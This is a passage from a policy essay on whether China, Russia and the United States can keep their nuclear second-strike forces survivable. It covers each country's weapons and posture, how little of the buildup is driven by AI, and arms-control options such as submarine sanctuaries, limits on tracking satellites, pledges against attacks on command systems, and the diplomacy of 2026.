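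This evidence is indirect. China would probably keep its real launch procedures secret, and Richter and Tom admit they cannot judge those procedures with high confidence. Some Chinese experts worry about false alarms. A writer in the military's newspaper used incidents from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. In 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

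Early launch also conflicts with China's tight control of its warheads, because China cannot retaliate within minutes using missiles whose warheads are in a storage depot. To make the system work against a surprise attack, Xi would have to let the Rocket Force keep warheads on its missiles while he was still removing its commanders for corruption. Submarines on patrol raise the same problem, because their crews must carry the warheads with them and may be out of contact. Keeping warheads in storage is safer in peacetime, but China would then need enough warning of an attack to distribute them.

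### Russia's mobile and novel weapons

Russia already has much of what China is building. It keeps silo missiles on high alert and has radars and satellites to warn of an attack. Its doctrine allows nuclear use once Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way. The country also has many road-mobile missiles, now mainly the Yars, a successor to the SS-25.

A posture of launching early depends on the warning system, which is vulnerable to attack. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. The attack was part of a conventional war, but a state that relies on launching early could have read it as preparation for an attack on its nuclear forces. Sending more missile trucks into the countryside makes Russia less dependent on warning, but the trucks need guards, fuel and reliable communications, and Moscow has to control every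 additional crew from a distance.

President Vladimir Putin presented two unusual weapons in March 2018 as answers to American missile defence. Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, which gives it a very long range. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast.

In October 2025 Russia announced successful tests of the Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon nuclear-powered torpedo. It said Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, an average of roughly 930 kilometres an hour, which is about as fast as an airliner. That is too slow for a surprise attack, and fighters could shoot the missile down if they found it. But it could take a long route around American radars and arrive hours after a war began. Putin ordered preparations for basing the missile, but neither weapon was known to be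 in regular service at the end of 2025.

Both weapons are better at getting past defences than at surviving a first strike. Poseidon needs a specially built submarine to carry it, and an attacker could destroy that submarine in port like any other. Zhao notes that Russia and China both worried about missile defence, but Russia chose new kinds of weapon while China chose hundreds of silos. Russia's arsenal was already large, and the New START treaty limited its deployed warheads. The treaty expired in 2026, which removed this limit on expansion (Choi, 2026, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*).

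### The American debate over force size

The United States relies mainly on submarines for survivability, and plans to replace its 14 Ohio-class boats with 12 of the Columbia class. The new boats have an electric drive that should make them quieter. Their reactors will not need refuelling, so each boat can spend more of its life on patrol. Each has 16 missile tubes, compared with the 20 now in use on an Ohio, so the fleet's total will fall from 280 to 192. The United States will therefore have fewer missiles that could carry extra warheads, and an enemy will have fewer boats to find.

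American planners disagree about whether China's new silos require more American warheads. Once China finishes building, it will have 320 desert silos and 48 for the DF-5 missile. The United States has about 1,700 long-range warheads deployed. If it kept half for Russia, as CSIS assumes, aiming two warheads at each Chinese silo would take 736 of the remaining 850 or so.

A congressional commission recommended in 2023 that the United States adapt its forces to the larger number of Chinese targets, and some analysts want it to deploy well over 2,000 warheads. FDD (2026) calls for a comprehensive review of American nuclear forces now that New START has expired. The US government reportedly considered nuclear strategy in a classified part of its January 2026 defence strategy.

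If the United States tries to match China's silo construction, it will have to add more warheads than China does. Each new silo requires two more American warheads, even if China leaves it empty. Adding those warheads gives Chinese planners a stronger reason to build more silos or to launch early. If China launches early, the American warheads will land on empty silos. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also points out that American strategy does not necessarily require the ability to hit every silo at once.

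Dropping counterforce would remove most of the need for extra warheads. The United States would then need only enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage to China and Russia, and that number would barely change if China built another hundred silos. Two arguments support this option. Acton argues that a nuclear war would be almost as terrible even with damage limitation, and Glaser and Fetter argue that damage limitation would add little to deterrence.

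Supporters of counterforce reply that allies may not believe a threat to destroy cities in response to a limited attack. Deliberately attacking civilians would also be illegal. But the United States could target conventional forces and military industry instead of nuclear forces or cities. A better argument for counterforce is that a president whose country was already under nuclear attack would want to destroy any enemy missiles that had not yet been fired. Even a modest reduction in the number of warheads landing on American cities could save millions of lives.

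That benefit depends on hitting the missiles before China launches them, so more warheads would help mainly if China decided not to launch early. This is a weak reason for a large expansion, especially if the expansion encouraged China to launch early.

### How much of this is about AI?

Very little of China's buildup can be traced to AI. Zhang dates the main decisions to 2015–16, and Zhao traces Xi's interest in a stronger missile force to 2012. Both describe fears of accurate weapons, satellites and missile defence. AI could make these more effective, but neither Zhang nor Zhao cites it as a cause of the original decision.

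Chinese experts have discussed AI more directly since at least 2019. An article from the Jamestown Foundation describes their concern that AI could help the United States find targets, direct swarms of drones against launchers and command posts, and break into nuclear networks. One Chinese study from March 2025 argues that American use of AI raises the requirements for China's deterrent and will lead China to make its missiles more mobile and better at getting past defences. The study provides the most direct link between AI and a larger or better force, but it is an analyst's prediction and does not show why the government acted.

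Other Chinese experts doubt the threat. One 2020 study argued that drones with conventional explosives could not destroy reinforced silos, and that mountains, caves and the size of the ocean would make it hard for them to hunt mobile launchers and submarines.

Russia's novel weapons and the American Columbia-class submarines also began for other reasons. Putin presented the weapons as answers to missile defence, and the United States needed to replace its ageing submarines. The American debate over warheads is mostly about the number of Chinese silos, which anyone can count in satellite images without AI.

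AI has a clearer role in China's research on early warning. Some Chinese analysts hope it will tell real attacks from false alarms and give leaders more time to decide. Others warn that real examples of nuclear attack are too scarce to train it well, and that an enemy could feed it misleading data.

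## What could arms control do to protect second-strike forces?

When a state protects its deterrent by building more missiles or preparing to launch them sooner, its rivals usually feel less safe. An agreement might avoid this by limiting the means of attack instead. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US New START negotiating team, argued in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that sensors and AI could end concealment within 20 to 25 years. One possible response was to negotiate over keeping retaliatory forces viable. She expected the main nuclear powers to lose concealment at about the same time, and suggested that this equal vulnerability might be stabilising.

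Vulnerable weapons, unlike vulnerable cities, give each side a reason to strike first. That is a good reason to negotiate, but it is much less clear what a treaty could limit.

### What warhead limits leave out

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It did not limit radar satellites, sonar arrays, attack submarines or software. If two rivals each had 100 mobile launchers, and each could find and destroy half of the other's, 50 would survive an attack. If a treaty then halved both forces and better software raised the share each could find and destroy to 90 per cent, only five would survive, even though both sides had obeyed the treaty. At that rate, each side would need 500 launchers for 50 to survive.

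Warhead limits still help in some ways, because an attacker with fewer warheads is less able to bombard every road a missile truck might be on. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which are the most tempting targets for a first strike. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. But it showed that negotiators can restrict counterforce directly when the dangerous equipment is easy to identify and count.

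Most sensors are harder to restrict because they have other uses. A radar satellite can map floods or support a conventional war, and a hydrophone on the seabed can record whales. *Fluid Foundations* (Mendenhall 2018) describes how oceanographers in the late 1940s discovered the sound channels that made long-range listening possible. The US military kept some ocean measurements secret because they were useful for hiding and finding submarines. A ban on submarine detection would therefore have to restrict a lot of ocean science or somehow separate it from naval research.

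Limits on software would be even harder to verify. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that even if states agreed on rules for AI, compliance might be too hard to verify for an agreement to be feasible. Baker looks especially at large-scale AI development, which needs thousands of chips that inspectors could try to count. But a program that recognises trucks in radar images can need far less hardware, and an army could install it on computers it already owns.

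### The verification dilemma

The satellites that count missile trucks for a treaty can also help an attacker find the trucks. According to War on the Rocks, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because of problems like this, where access that lets a state confirm its rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Vaynman (2021) adds in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology therefore doesn't always make agreements easier to reach.

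Mendenhall argues that openness about what weapons a state has can help negotiations, but that openness about where they are is more likely to be destabilising. Earlier treaties separated the two fairly well. *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith 2020) describes continuous monitoring at missile factories in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah, where inspectors could count mobile missiles as they left the factory without tracking where they went afterwards. New START and its 1991 predecessor also forbade concealment that hindered verification, but exempted ordinary concealment practices at missile bases.

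Inspectors need much less information than an attacker does. Suppose a treaty allows 100 launchers, each with a registered number, and the owner secretly builds 20 more. Inspectors who checked 12 of the 120 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one illegal launcher, though the owner would try to keep the illegal ones away from them. An attacker who located the same 12 would still face the other 108. A month-old photograph of a mobile launcher can also be good evidence for an inspector, but it is nearly useless for targeting because the launcher can move.

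The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes "cooperative technical means", a way to verify limits without sending people to the sites. A state might, for example, park its launchers in the open at an agreed hour so that satellites can count them, and then disperse them. That would reveal the number of launchers but not their later positions. However, a rival with enough satellites could keep watching as they drove away, so the difference between counting launchers and tracking them matters less as satellites improve.

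### Sanctuaries for submarines

The main proposals differ in how well anyone could check them.

| Proposal | What it would limit | How others could check | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSBN sanctuaries | Submarine hunting in agreed waters | Sensors along the boundary | US Navy, states with rival claims to the waters |
| No trailing | Following SSBNs, especially from port | Only if the SSBN or its escorts detect the pursuer | US and British navies |
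| Fewer tracking satellites | Number of radar satellites | Observation from the ground | Armed forces, satellite companies |
| No attacks on NC3 | Physical and cyber attacks on command and warning systems | Easy for most physical attacks, very hard for intrusions | Planners of conventional war |
| Data exchanges and launch notices | Surprise and false alarms | Satellites, inspections | China, which values secrecy |
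| Unilateral restraint | Whatever a state chooses to give up | Depends on the weapon | Domestic opponents |

The oldest proposal is to create sanctuaries for missile submarines, zones free of anti-submarine warfare. According to The Simons Foundation's *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (2018), during the Cold War strategists, peace researchers and some military planners suggested such zones, many of them in the Arctic, because they worried that an accident between a missile submarine and its pursuer could escalate. The Soviet Union also proposed such zones. An article published by the Naval Submarine League, an American submariners' association, criticized American arms-control advocates for raising the idea with visiting Soviet delegations.

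The proposals failed mainly because the United States was ahead. The Federation of American Scientists (1986) reported that supporters of the Maritime Strategy thought threatening Soviet missile submarines would press Moscow to end a conventional war. When Mikhail Gorbachev proposed naval limits, The Christian Science Monitor's *Gorbachev's Sly Naval Proposals* objected that only the United States would make real concessions. Then the Cold War ended, and Washington lost interest. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, took on a study in 1990 to prepare for possible naval negotiations, but closed it when negotiations began to seem remote.

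Ambassador Linton Brooks, a former submarine commander, later argued that limits on submarine operations were unnecessary. He wrote that no prudent planner could assume an attack would reach even a large fraction of Russia's missile submarines. This is a good reason to doubt that a disarming strike would work, but a weaker answer to Posen's worry about escalation, because a government might panic after losing only a few boats.

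*Partitioning Nuclear Oceans* offers a more detailed scheme in which each country's missile submarines would patrol in reserved zones. Foreign warships with conventional weapons could enter but would be barred from trailing the submarines, and attempts to detect the submarines might also be limited. Internationally monitored picket lines would check that nuclear-armed submarines did not cross the boundaries.

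Monitoring the boundary of a submarine sanctuary would take far fewer sensors than monitoring its interior. A circular zone of 3 million square kilometres has a perimeter of about 6,100 kilometres, so about 310 sensors with a 10-kilometre detection radius could surround it, compared with about 9,500 to cover the inside. But the boundary sensors could not show whether an attack submarine that had entered legally was hunting missile submarines. Monitors would have to watch the interior to find out, which would require much of the ocean surveillance that the sanctuary is meant to prevent.

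A rival would also know where to look for submarines that stayed in a sanctuary. If a submarine that could have used 30 million square kilometres stayed within 3 million, a rival that broke the rules could search its patrol area ten times as fast. The United States would therefore give up far more than Russia and China, which already rely on bastions. China's neighbours would probably object to a Chinese zone in the South China Sea, where several of them claim the same waters.

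A ban on trailing SSBNs would not confine any state's submarines, but a state would have to detect the pursuer to prove a violation. A narrower peacetime rule against waiting outside SSBN ports looks more practical, because trailing usually begins there and a state has its best chance of detecting an intruder close to home. The rule could protect Britain's only SSBN on patrol, but it could also hinder British efforts to detect Russian attack submarines as they leave port, because British forces could not easily watch for those while ignoring Russian SSBNs.

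### Mobile launchers and command systems

MacDonald estimates that tracking mobile launchers would take at least 50 radar satellites, so states could agree to cap their fleets below that number. Outsiders could count the satellites but could not always tell what they were for. A state could also get around the cap by using an ally's satellites. By the Congressional Budget Office's formula, a state with 20 satellites would have a given place in view about 27 per cent of the time, and adding an ally's 20 would raise that to about 47 per cent. Commercial satellites would raise it further, and the cap would not limit drones.

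A treaty could more easily protect states' freedom to hide their missiles than restrict their rivals' efforts to find them. It could let states use tunnels, nets and decoys freely in the field, while inspectors counted real missiles at the factory gate. States would then not have to verify what software their rivals were running. But inspectors would need to be confident that there was no secret factory and that none of the decoys was a real missile.

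States could easily draft a pledge not to attack NC3, but they would struggle to trust each other to keep it. They would notice an attack on a radar or command bunker, but they might not notice an intruder in a computer network, who would try to stay hidden. Inspectors could not search for an intruder without learning how the network works. Entanglement is another problem, because a state that promised to spare a satellite used for nuclear warning would have to leave it alone even when it was helping the enemy in a conventional war.

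A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial precedent. The two states agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and they exchange lists of the sites every year, but the agreement does not mention command systems. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, although India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. If Kimball is right, this kind of pledge may not restrain a state much once fighting has begun. It could still discourage peacetime intrusions by making them more embarrassing for a state that is caught.

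Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions in command systems from leading to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks are more practical in one respect, because each state would change its own equipment. They would guard against the owner's AI but would not keep out a rival's hackers.

### Data exchanges and unilateral restraint

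Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the planned launch and impact areas. Such notice makes each side less likely to mistake a test for an attack. States could also give notice of exercises in which mobile launchers disperse, without announcing where the launchers were going. A rival would then have less reason to think it had only hours to strike.

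Such notices would be useful mainly for reducing false alarms, which become more dangerous when vulnerable forces are on high alert. They would not make any weapon harder to destroy. Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations. These reports could correct exaggerated fears about a rival's systems, but governments would probably leave out their ability to find submarines.

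A state could also act alone, by keeping its attack submarines away from a rival's bastion during a crisis, as Posen recommended, or by deciding not to build a large missile defence. The submarines could move away quickly but return within days. Not starting a missile-defence system is more reassuring because building one takes years, but the state has to make that decision long before the crisis.

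The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that restraint should begin with words and actions that test an adversary's intentions. It raises the questions of whether the United States would explicitly base its forces, including missile defences, on mutual vulnerability with China, and whether China would refrain from using force against Taiwan if Taiwan did not assert its independence. Domestic politics can block both steps, because leaders may expect compromise to hurt them more at home than it helps them abroad.

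### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century. President Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting its main limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The administration wanted a "new era" of arms control that included China.

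Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. If there was such a deal, it produced no treaty. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was refusing dialogue under current conditions. In late September, the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

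In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These measures could help in a crisis, but they do not limit any weapon or sensor.

On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, where they reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The three countries have also held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, but the Arms Control Association says it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

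China has consistently rejected three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association proposes that the five countries instead freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to put extra warheads on existing missiles and bombers. This would stop the United States from using stored warheads to target China's new silos. But it would also stop China from adding launchers, while leaving the United States free to improve its sensors and missile defences. Beijing would probably want limits on those too, or at least on missile defence, which is easier to observe.

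Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Kimball calls keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, and says that states have not agreed on what it means.

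Human control over nuclear use is worth having because it lowers the risk that a machine will start a war, but it does not limit the sensing used to find nuclear forces. A missile submarine found by AI is just as vulnerable when a human orders the attack, and a president could personally approve every step of a disarming strike.
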